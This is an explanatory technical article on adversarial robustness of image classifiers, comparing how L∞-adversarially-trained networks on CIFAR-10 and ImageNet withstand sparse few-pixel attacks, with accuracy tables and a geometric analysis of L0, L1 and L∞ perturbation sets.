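# Why L∞ adversarial training leaves image classifiers vulnerable to sparse attacks

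## Background: perturbation budgets, norms and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's answer becomes wrong. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on altered pictures with their correct labels. In the usual version, the alterations can affect every pixel but change no colour value by more than a small fixed amount, which limits the L∞ norm of the alteration. Networks trained this way withstand such alterations reasonably well, but an attacker who changes only a handful of pixels by larger amounts can usually still fool them.

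### Pictures as lists of numbers

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The test set is 10,000 of these. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky explains that each image is stored as 1,024 bytes for red, then 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue, with each byte holding a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 turns the image into a vector x of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change to the image is a second vector, δ, of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. Every entry of x + δ must also lie between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

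How large is a given change? The usual answers belong to one family, the p-norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Suppose an attacker raises the red value of one pixel by 0.6, lowers the blue value of the same pixel by 0.3, and raises the green value of a second pixel by 0.2. The other 3,069 entries of δ are zero.

| Size | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many entries differ from zero | 3 colour values, or 2 pixels |
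| L1 | sum of the absolute values | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7 |
| L∞ | largest absolute value | 0.6 |

L1 and L2 are the Lp formula with p = 1 and p = 2, and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 is called a norm but is not strictly one, because doubling every entry of δ doubles the other three but does not change L0.

The L0 row has two results because changes to a colour image can be counted by pixel or by single colour value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, also count pixels, because they consider sparsity in pixels more meaningful for images than sparsity in single colour values. A limit of k pixels therefore lets the attacker change up to 3k values. Twenty pixels are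 about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and hold 60 of its 3,072 values. As Carlini and Wagner concede, none of these measures exactly captures what a person would notice, but researchers use them because they are simple and precise.

### Budgets, margins and robust accuracy

An attacker with no limits could replace an image of a frog with one of a truck, so a robustness test must specify in advance which changes are allowed. This set of allowed changes is called the perturbation budget. An L∞ budget of radius ε contains every perturbation δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. An L0 budget of k pixels contains every δ that changes at most k pixels, and those pixels can take any value. A dense attack changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, usually within an L∞ budget. A sparse attack works within an L0 budget.

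The radii are set by convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses ε = 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. These values come from earlier work, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter the true label. At 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may change to anything from 92 to 108. The ranking has boards for L∞, L2 and natural image corruptions, but none for L0. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 robust models from the L∞ board for CIFAR-10 and 20 from the L2 board, so "robust" on its own has mostly meant robust to dense changes.

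Whether a change fools the classifier depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class, "frog", scores 4.1 and the runner-up, "cat", scores 2.6, the margin is 1.5. If the attacker's change lowers "frog" to 2.9 and raises "cat" to 3.3, the margin is −0.4 and the classifier labels the image "cat". *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of sparse attacks, defines an attack as successful exactly when the margin falls below zero. Before then, the attacker can use the margin to check whether the search is making progress.

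Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. A model that gets 87 images in 100 right, and still gets 46 right under attack, has a robust accuracy of 46%. (Dividing by 87 instead would give 53%.) The exact figure would account for every change in the budget, but computing it is NP-hard for budgets defined by a norm, even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. An attack that finds an adversarial example shows that the model is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

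### Training against the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, S for the budget, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, the program runs the attack on each batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions.

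For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. One step for an L∞ budget is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

∇ₓL is the input gradient, a list of 3,072 derivatives, one for each colour value. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. PGD uses the sign of each derivative but ignores its size. It raises a value by the step size α if the derivative is positive and lowers it by α if the derivative is negative.

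Under an L∞ limit, the attacker does best to use only the sign of each derivative and ignore its magnitude, as long as the loss is roughly linear nearby. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the argument. Each value may move by ε regardless of what the others do, so the attacker raises the loss most by moving every value the full distance in its harmful direction. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, derivatives that average only 0.01 in size raise the loss by about 0.96, with each value contributing about 0.0003 on average.

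After the move comes the projection, written Π, which brings the picture back inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. Take a red value that began at 100 and that earlier steps have raised to 107. A positive derivative sends it to 109, one more than the budget allows, and the projection puts it back to 108. A blue value that began at 3 and now stands at 1, with a negative derivative, would go to −1. The budget has room for that but the image format does not, so the value stops at 0. Because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately, projection amounts to this kind of clipping and costs almost nothing. Seven such steps, from a random starting point inside the budget, made up the attack on one training image. (An L0 budget is a much more awkward, non-convex set, which is why sparse attacks need methods of their own.)

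The number of steps used to generate adversarial training examples matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on examples made with a single large step, which cut the error rate on single-step adversarial examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, networks trained against single-step attacks overfit to the narrow set of images those attacks produce and show no resistance to PGD, which takes several steps.

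To support their case for PGD, they started the attack from 100,000 random points in the L∞ budget for each of five test images from a digit set and from CIFAR-10. The searches ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They concluded that other attacks using only gradients would be unlikely to find a much higher loss, and conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. For the outer step, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is the right one for adjusting the weights. However, the theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for these networks. The adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

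The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Later work improved robust accuracy, and by March 2021 the best entry in the RobustBench ranking had reached 66.56% with the help of extra training data.

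### Attacks with and without gradients

PGD is a first-order attack, which means it uses the first derivatives of the score or the loss with respect to the input. Such attacks are fast because one backward pass through the network gives the direction in which to change each colour value.

A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. It changes a square patch at a random position, keeps the change if the margin falls, discards it otherwise, and repeats this up to thousands of times per image.

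The slower method is worth using because gradients can be misleading. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, define gradient masking as occurring when the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. A first-order attack then misses those examples, and the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show a simple case. A network was so confident that its loss was almost flat, and the computer rounded its input gradients to zero, so PGD made no progress. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of the network's answers, and the same attack then gave a much lower robust accuracy.

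Gradient masking is common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on a form of it. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was not among the seven. Croce and Hein responded to the problem with AutoAttack, which runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square Attack on the images that are still classified correctly. They tested it on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but two, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but it can still overestimate robustness. Zhang and colleagues studied a defence that kept 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and about 11% under attacks adapted to the defence.

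### What one budget leaves open

The attacker enters the min-max objective only through the set S. If training drives the inner maximum close to zero, no change in S can fool the network, but this gives no guarantee about changes outside S. Turning one black pixel white is a change of L∞ size 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, so L∞ training never includes such an image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, observe that defences built for one type of change typically offer no guarantee against others and sometimes make the model more vulnerable to them. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, across ten current models from RobustBench, robustness under the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 points lower than under L∞ alone.

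A classifier's accuracy against each type of attack does not determine how often it withstands both. If it labels half the test images correctly under a dense attack and half under a sparse one, the share it labels correctly in both cases could be anything from zero to half. This share is the union robust accuracy, and it is the relevant measure when an attacker can choose the more effective attack for each image. Tramèr and Boneh warn that even an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither.

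The missing guarantee does not explain the failure. Neural networks regularly classify pictures unlike any in their training data, and a person who recognises a frog through faint noise will usually recognise it with twenty ruined pixels too. One could therefore reasonably hope that a network that had learned to ignore the noise would also cope with the ruined pixels. The remaining questions are why so little of the protection carries over, and whether this results from how people now train these networks or from a limit on any classifier.

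## How easily L∞-trained models are fooled by a few pixels

Researchers recolour a few pixels in each image to test how well L∞-trained classifiers, mostly publicly available ones, resist sparse attacks. On photographs, an L∞-trained classifier usually withstands more altered pixels than one with only ordinary training. But altering twenty pixels per CIFAR-10 image still makes it misclassify more than nine in ten of the images it had classified correctly.

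### Twenty pixels in a CIFAR-10 image

Zhong and Liu made the broadest comparison. They attacked one undefended CIFAR-10 network and ten publicly available adversarially trained networks: four trained on L∞ changes of radius 8/255, four on L2 changes of radius 0.5, and two on L1 changes of radius 12. They used sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which runs two gradient-based attacks and a random search and counts an image as fooled if any of the three succeeds. The table gives robust accuracy on the full test set of 10,000 images when the attacker may change 10 or 20 pixels. The last column divides the 20-pixel figure by clean accuracy to give the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack.

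| Trained on | Network | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | Correct answers surviving 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | ResNet-18 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | PreActResNet-18, generated images | 87.4% | 23.2% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| L∞ | ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 25.0% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| L∞ | WideResNet-28-10, modified loss | 92.2% | 23.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| L∞ | WideResNet-28-10, diffusion images | 92.4% | 22.6% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
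| L2 | PreActResNet-18 | 90.6% | 34.5% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| L2 | ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 30.6% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| L2 | WideResNet-28-10, diffusion images | 95.2% | 43.1% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| L2 | WideResNet-28-10, data augmentation | 91.8% | 43.8% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| L1 | PreActResNet-18, first method | 80.7% | 45.9% | 16.9% | 20.9% |
| L1 | PreActResNet-18, second method | 76.2% | 43.2% | 16.8% | 22.0% |

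Changing twenty pixels cuts the undefended network's accuracy from 93.9% to zero. The four L∞-trained networks fall to between 5.3% and 6.7%, so the attacks overturn 92 to 94% of their correct answers. These networks vary widely in size and their clean accuracies span almost eight points, but their robust accuracies lie within a point and a half of each other. The network with the lowest clean accuracy happens to be the most robust.

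Training on L2 changes helps more than L∞ training at 10 pixels, but its advantage is less reliable at 20. The table allows a fairly direct comparison for two training methods, since it includes L∞ and L2 versions of each on the same type of network. For the WideResNet trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model, the L2 version keeps 43.1% at 10 pixels, compared with 22.6% for the L∞ version, and the L2 version is still ahead at 20. For the ResNet-18, the L2 version leads by 5.6 points at 10 pixels but trails by 1.8 at 20.

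The L1-trained networks are the most robust of the ten at 20 pixels. At 10 pixels, they keep about 57% of their initially correct answers. Zhong and Liu suggest that attacks within an L1 budget tend to produce fairly sparse changes, so these networks have already trained on something similar to the test. This robustness comes with lower clean accuracy, at 76% to 81%.

The networks rank in the same order on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, when the attacker may change 10 pixels. Accuracy under attack is 0.1% for the undefended network, between 6.1% and 11.6% for four L∞-trained networks, and 17.3% and 18.5% for two L1-trained networks.

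All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a newer attack has already lowered the ones for CIFAR-10. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced GRS, a random search that uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try. The study tested the same four L∞-trained networks, and a fifth with a different design, on 1,000 or 2,000 test images each. On those images, the original four had a robust accuracy of 5.2% to 7.6% against sAA alone, and 2.6% to 4.2% when an image had to survive both attacks. GRS therefore broke 40% to 50% of the images that had survived sAA. The fifth network's robust accuracy against both attacks was 7.4%.

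### How many more pixels the attacker needs

A 20-pixel test misses much of what L∞ training achieves, because the undefended network's robust accuracy falls to zero with far fewer pixels. The same study also varied the number of pixels. The next table shows robust accuracy under sAA for three networks: an undefended PreActResNet-18, the L∞-trained PreActResNet-18 from the table above, and the L2-trained ResNet-18. Dashes mark untested combinations.

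| Pixels changed | Undefended | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| 8 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| 15 | – | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 20 | – | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | – | 0.7% | 0.0% |

When the attacker may change five pixels, the L∞-trained network still classifies 44.3% of the images correctly, about half of its clean accuracy, while the undefended network classifies only 5.7% correctly. The L∞-trained network falls to a similar accuracy, 6.3%, only when the attacker may change 20 pixels. Likewise, three pixels reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 20.6%, while ten reduce the L∞-trained network's to 23.6%. At eight and thirty pixels, respectively, their accuracies are 0.6% and 0.7%. For this pair of networks, L∞ training therefore forces the attacker to change three to four times as many pixels to do similar damage,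 but thirty pixels are still only 3% of the image.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) was the first paper to test this, and it found a smaller gain. Its attack looks for the fewest pixels it can alter to change the classifier's answer. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image, then changes one colour value at a time, starting with the one that moves the image fastest towards the boundary. When a value reaches the end of its permitted range, the attack goes on to the next. If the image has still not crossed the real boundary, which is curved, the attack fits a new flat approximation and repeats the process.

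On an undefended ResNet-18, SparseFool changed a median of 1.27% of a CIFAR-10 image's pixels, or about 13. On an L∞-trained ResNet-18 with 82.17% clean accuracy, it changed 2.44%, or about 25. Modas and colleagues judged that L∞ training does not significantly improve robustness to sparse changes. This twofold increase is probably a less reliable estimate than the later three- to fourfold one, because SparseFool changed far more pixels than necessary. In the same experiments, a much slower evolutionary search fooled the undefended ResNet-18 by changing 0.2% of the pixels, or about two per image.

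Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, fixed the number of changed pixels at ten and counted the images that were still classified correctly. Their attack, CornerSearch, first sets each pixel to each of eight extreme colours, such as black, white or pure red, which produces 8,192 trial images for one CIFAR-10 image. It ranks these single-pixel changes by how far they push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Then it tries random combinations of the 100 best, drawing the top-ranked change 199 times as often as the hundredth.

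On 500 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under sparse attack was 2.2% for an undefended network, 10.8% for an L∞-trained one, and 13.8% for an L2-trained one. Their clean accuracies were 88.4%, 79.9% and 80.4%, so 2.5%, 13.5% and 17.2% of their correct answers survived the attack. Croce and Hein concluded that L∞ training does not help against sparse attacks. That conclusion fits their results on handwritten digits, where L∞ training made the network more vulnerable, but it is too strong for the CIFAR-10 results.

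L∞-trained networks have also improved since then. When Zhong and Liu ran CornerSearch at ten pixels on their four L∞-trained networks, robust accuracy was between 36.7% and 40.9%, more than three times the 2019 figure. The attack was about as effective against undefended networks in both studies, leaving robust accuracy of 3.2% in one and 2.2% in the other, so most of the difference probably comes from the L∞-trained networks. Work to improve L∞ robustness and clean accuracy seems to have improved sparse robustness too. The newer networks still lose most of that sparse robustness when a stronger attack can change twenty pixels.

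### Fifty pixels in fifty thousand

A few pixels might matter less in ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Researchers usually scale them to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, so fifty pixels are 0.1% of the image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacked one undefended and four L∞-trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. The first three columns of figures show robust accuracy under sAA, and the last shows robust accuracy under sAA and GRS combined.

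| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 50 pixels, sAA and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-18, L∞-trained | 11.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (first) | 19.1% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (second) | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| XCiT-S12, L∞-trained | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% | 23.4% |

Among the ResNet-50s, L∞ training makes less difference than it did on CIFAR-10. At 20 pixels, the undefended network falls between the two L∞-trained ones, but gaps of a point or so mean little on 1,000 images. The L∞-trained networks do five points better at 50 pixels and three or four points better at 100. The smaller L∞-trained ResNet-18 does worse than the undefended ResNet-50 at 20 pixels, but those two networks differ in size as well as training.

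Robust accuracy alone can mislead here, because a network with fewer correct answers to begin with has fewer to lose. The right comparison is again the share of correct answers that survive. The study's weaker attacks set an upper limit on this share, because a network's clean accuracy must be at least as high as its accuracy under attack. The undefended ResNet-50 still classifies 48.2% of images correctly under a weak attack, so at most 2.6/48.2, or 5.4%, of its correct answers survive sAA at 50 pixels. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 21% for the first L∞-trained ResNet-50 and 24% for the second. Both of their shares are at least 7.6%, since clean accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the L∞-trained ResNet-50s are more robust than the undefended one at 50 pixels by this measure too.

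For the XCiT-S12 the share is at least 28.4%, more than the ResNet-50s can reach, so its high clean accuracy does not fully explain its high robust accuracy. Attacks also need far more pixels to fool this network. With 100 pixels they reduce its robust accuracy to 14.7%, not far below that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50s under 20-pixel attacks.

Weak attacks are another possible explanation. The three attacks in sAA do not agree well on the XCiT. At 50 pixels, 40.3% of images survive its random search alone, but only 28.4% survive all three attacks. However, GRS broke about 18% of the images that had survived sAA on the XCiT and about 20% on each L∞-trained ResNet-50, so there is no sign that sAA misses an unusually large proportion of adversarial examples on the XCiT.

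The design of the network may matter more. XCiT is a transformer, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly, whereas ResNets build up their answer from small neighbouring patches. But design alone doesn't seem to explain XCiT's advantage, which was slight on small images. The fifth L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network in the study was also an XCiT-S12, and at 20 pixels it kept 8.9% under sAA, compared with 5.2% to 7.6% for the other four. The advantage might depend on image size, or on how its developers trained the ImageNet version.

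The study includes no undefended XCiT, so it is unclear how much of the 28.4% comes from L∞ training. An undefended XCiT might score nearly as high, and then the exception would be weak evidence about whether dense robustness carries over to sparse attacks. If it fell to 2% or 3%, like the undefended ResNet-50, L∞ training would be adding far more sparse robustness to this network than to the others.

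### Large changes and small ones

Two experiments help to show whether L∞-trained networks fail because the attacker changes few pixels or because each change is large.

Tramèr and Boneh tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ changes of radius 4/255, half the usual size. They attacked 1,000 images, once within that L∞ budget and once within an L1 budget of 2000/255, which limits the total change to about 7.8. An attacker can use that total to push seven colour values from one end of their range to the other, or to change several dozen values more modestly.

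The L∞-trained network classified 92.0% of clean images correctly, 71.0% under the L∞ attack, and 16.4% under the worst of three L1 attacks. Every image it classified correctly under the L1 attacks, it also classified correctly under the L∞ attack. An undefended network scored 0.0% under both, so L∞ training gave some L1 robustness. A network trained on L1 changes scored 66.2% under the same L1 attacks, so much higher robustness was possible at that L1 budget.

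The L∞ attack could make a larger total change than the L1 attack. If it moves all 3,072 colour values by 4/255, the changes add up to about 48, six times the L1 limit. The L∞-trained network is therefore vulnerable to a small total change that the attacker can distribute freely, even though it withstands a much larger one that the attacker has to spread evenly.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) examined the same question on ImageNet with L∞, L1 and L2 attacks. According to Tramèr and Boneh, the paper found that networks trained on one type of change were not robust to the others. The weakness therefore extends beyond CIFAR-10 and L∞ training.

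For the other experiment, Croce and Hein designed a second sparse attack, whose changes are small and hard for people to see. It can alter up to 100 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can only make each pixel brighter or darker, and only by an amount that the contrast with neighbouring pixels would hide. If x is a colour value and σ measures the local contrast, the new value must lie between (1 − 0.4σ)x and (1 + 0.4σ)x. A value of 0.8 where σ is 0.3 can therefore change by about 0.1, roughly three times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. Where the picture is uniform, σ is zero and the pixel cannot change.

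Against the more effective of two versions of this attack, the undefended network kept 27.6%, the L∞-trained one 50.4%, and the L2-trained one 53.2%. The same networks had kept 2.2%, 10.8% and 13.8% when the attacker could give ten pixels any colour. L∞ training therefore helps a good deal against sparse changes when each one is modest, but large changes to individual pixels still fool the network.

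### What counts as vulnerable

Changing a few pixels to arbitrary colours does little harm unless the attacker chooses them well, although enough such pixels would ruin any picture. Modas and colleagues tested this on four undefended ImageNet networks by setting randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, altering as many as SparseFool typically did. This changed the network's answer on 9.6% to 18.2% of images, while SparseFool changed it on all of them. In pictures of animals, SparseFool's changes often clustered around the head. On CIFAR-10, when the answer went from "bird" to "plane", the altered pixels sometimes resembled wings or a tail.

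The weakness therefore concerns an adversary who searches for the right pixels. A dead sensor or a speck of dust is a much milder test. L∞ training protects these photograph classifiers far less against such sparse attacks than against dense ones, but it seldom makes them worse. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every L∞-trained network did better under the strongest sparse attacks than the undefended network in the same study. The ImageNet ResNet-50s also did better at 50 and 100 pixels, and roughly tied at 20.

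## How the sets of dense and sparse changes differ in shape

The sets of images that dense and sparse changes can produce both contain the original image, but they extend from it in different directions. Robustness to every allowed dense change therefore implies little about robustness to sparse ones.

### Squares, diamonds and crosses

In an image with only two grey pixels, any change can be drawn as a point on a plane, with one axis for each pixel's change. An L∞ limit of ε allows a square of changes, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the other. At the square's corners, both pixels change by the full ε. An L1 limit of r allows a diamond with its corners on the axes, because the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most r. An L0 limit of one pixel allows a cross that lies along the axes, and each arm ends where that pixel reaches black (0) or white (1). The arms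 usually differ in length, since a pixel at 0.8, for example, can rise by 0.2 or fall by 0.8.

With three pixels, the L∞ square becomes a cube and the L1 diamond becomes an octahedron, the three-dimensional cross-polytope. The set allowed by the L0 budget is three line segments if one pixel may change, or three rectangles that cross at the original image if two may change. In general, this set is a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of which pixels to change.

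The cube and the octahedron are convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted changes is also a permitted change. The set of changes allowed by an L0 budget is not convex. With a budget of one pixel, an attacker may brighten either of two pixels by 0.2, but the change halfway between these two options brightens both pixels by 0.1 and exceeds the budget.

### The same sets with 3,072 colour values

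For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the L∞ cube has 2^3,072 corners, a number with 925 digits, while the L1 cross-polytope has 6,144. Both shapes become far more pointed as the number of dimensions grows. A corner of a three-dimensional cube is 1.7 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, but in 3,072 dimensions it is 55 times as far. The same ratios hold for the cross-polytope. Its corners lie along the axes, while the cube's corners point as far away from every axis as possible.

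The set of changes that an L0 budget allows is made up of a huge number of flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five pixels in a 28 × 28 greyscale image. There are about 5 × 10^41 ways to choose twenty pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and each choice gives a 60-dimensional piece.

The next table gives the largest possible sizes of a dense change and a twenty-pixel change, and the size of the twenty-pixel change after shrinking each value's change to 8/255.

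| Change | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Twenty pixels, each value by 1 | 60 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |
| The same twenty pixels, each value by 8/255 | 60 | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.031 |

The dense change is larger in total, but the sparse one is more than four times as large in L2 and 32 times as large in L∞. A single pixel that goes from black to white has an L2 size of 1.73, almost as much as a dense change to the whole image. (These are maxima. From a mid-grey start, each value can move by only 0.5, which halves every size in the second row.)

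The last row shows the part of the sparse change that fits within the L∞ budget. This part has 3.1% of the full change's L1 size, so a network that withstands every change within the budget is guaranteed to withstand only a much weaker version of the twenty-pixel attack.

For any ordinary choice of radii, the L1 and L∞ balls each contain changes that the other lacks. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, an L1 ball fits inside an L∞ ball of radius ε only if the L1 radius is at most ε, and contains the L∞ ball only if the L1 radius is at least 3,072ε. At the usual ε of 8/255, these limits are about 0.03 and 96.4, and the usual L1 radius of 12 lies between them.

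The overlap in volume between an L1 ball and an L∞ ball is a poor guide to whether attacks in the two balls find the same adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, used an L1 radius of 2 and an L∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Most of that L1 ball's volume lies inside the L∞ ball, because a typical point in it spreads a total change of 2 over all 3,072 values in the image, changing each by about a twelfth of the L∞ limit. But when they attacked an undefended network, none of the adversarial examples found in either ball fell inside the other. The result was the same on three other image datasets.

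### Damage to a linear score

The two attacks are easiest to compare on a linear score, w·x + b, where each colour value counts in proportion to its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a dense attacker, who can change every value by up to ε, can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker with an L1 budget of r does best to put the whole change into the value with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by r‖w‖∞. The dual of a norm measures how far a budget of size 1 in that norm can move a linear score, so L1 and L∞ are duals of each other.

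*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives the exact worst case for an L0 budget of k pixels. Each colour value in a pixel is scored by multiplying its absolute weight by the distance the value can move in the harmful direction, and the pixel's total is the sum of its three colour scores. The attacker changes the k pixels with the largest totals.

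Suppose that the 60 largest weights belong to twenty pixels, and that each of those values can travel a distance a. The sparse attack does more damage than the dense one when

$$a\sum_{i \in T}|w_i| > \varepsilon\|w\|_1, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\sum_{i \in T}|w_i|}{\|w\|_1} > \frac{\varepsilon}{a}$$

where T is the set of those 60 values. With ε = 8/255 and a = 1, the sparse attack wins once the 60 weights hold more than 3.1% of the total. With a = 0.5, they must hold more than 6.3%. The 60 values are 2% of all values, so if every weight had the same size, the dense attack would win.

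Slightly uneven weights are enough to reverse this. If the weights came independently from a bell curve centred on zero, the 60 largest would hold about 6.5% of the total. Those 60 would rarely fall in just twenty pixels, but the twenty pixels with the most weight would hold about 4.4%, which is enough to reverse the result when a = 1 but not when a = 0.5.

A linear classifier that limits the damage from dense changes can still concentrate its weights on a few pixels. Consider two linear classifiers whose absolute weights each add up to 1. One spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 input values, and the other puts all of it on the 60 values of twenty pixels. The dense attack lowers both scores by 0.031. Changing those twenty pixels fully lowers the first score by 0.020 and the second by up to 1. Training a linear classifier against dense changes favors a small ‖w‖₁ relative to its margin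 but does not favor spreading the weights out, and in practice L∞ training tends to concentrate them.

### How L1 stands in for L0

Researchers interested in sparse changes often train and test with L1 budgets, because gradient methods work better on a convex set. Suppose an attacker may change at most k values, each by at most 1 in either direction. The convex hull of these changes, the smallest convex set that contains them all, is exactly the set of changes that lie in the L1 ball of radius k and move no value by more than 1.

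The hull and the cut ball are the same shape because each contains the other. Every permitted change has an L1 size of at most k and an L∞ size of at most 1, so it lies in both the ball and the cube. Both are convex, so the hull lies in them too. Conversely, each corner of the cut ball moves exactly k values by 1, which makes it a permitted sparse change. A convex shape of this kind is the hull of its corners, so the cut ball lies in the hull of the sparse changes. With three values and k = 2, the shape is an octahedron with its six points cut off.

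A linear score has the same maximum and minimum over the hull as over the original set, because no point on a line segment can score higher or lower than both ends. A linear classifier that withstands all these sparse changes therefore also withstands every weighted average of them, including the dense ones. A change of 60/3,072, or about 5/255, to all 3,072 values has an L1 size of 60, so it lies in the hull for k = 60. Such a classifier would be safe from dense changes of up to about 5/255, which is more than 60% of the usual radius of 8/255. Safety from dense changes gives much weaker protection against sparse ones. A linear classifier that is safe at an L∞ radius of 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand a change to one value only if that change is at most 8/255.

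The set of allowed changes to a real image is less symmetrical, because a value near white has little room to rise. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore measure each change as a fraction of the available distance. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 covers half the distance to 0. In colour images, a pixel's fraction is the largest of the fractions for its three channels, and the hull contains every valid image whose pixel fractions add up to at most k.

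With many inputs, the rescaled L1 ball has almost the same volume as the hull, which is the ball cut to the inputs' allowed ranges, but their extremes can still differ greatly. In an example from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, three inputs can range from −1 to 1 and are currently −0.3, 0 and 0.65. The score is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, currently 3.95. An attacker who may change two inputs lowers the score most by raising the second to 1 and lowering the third to −1, which brings it to −10.6. If all three inputs could change, the minimum would be −12. Over the rescaled L1 ball without the cut, the minimum is −19.15, because the ball includes points that move the third input twice as far as its range allows.

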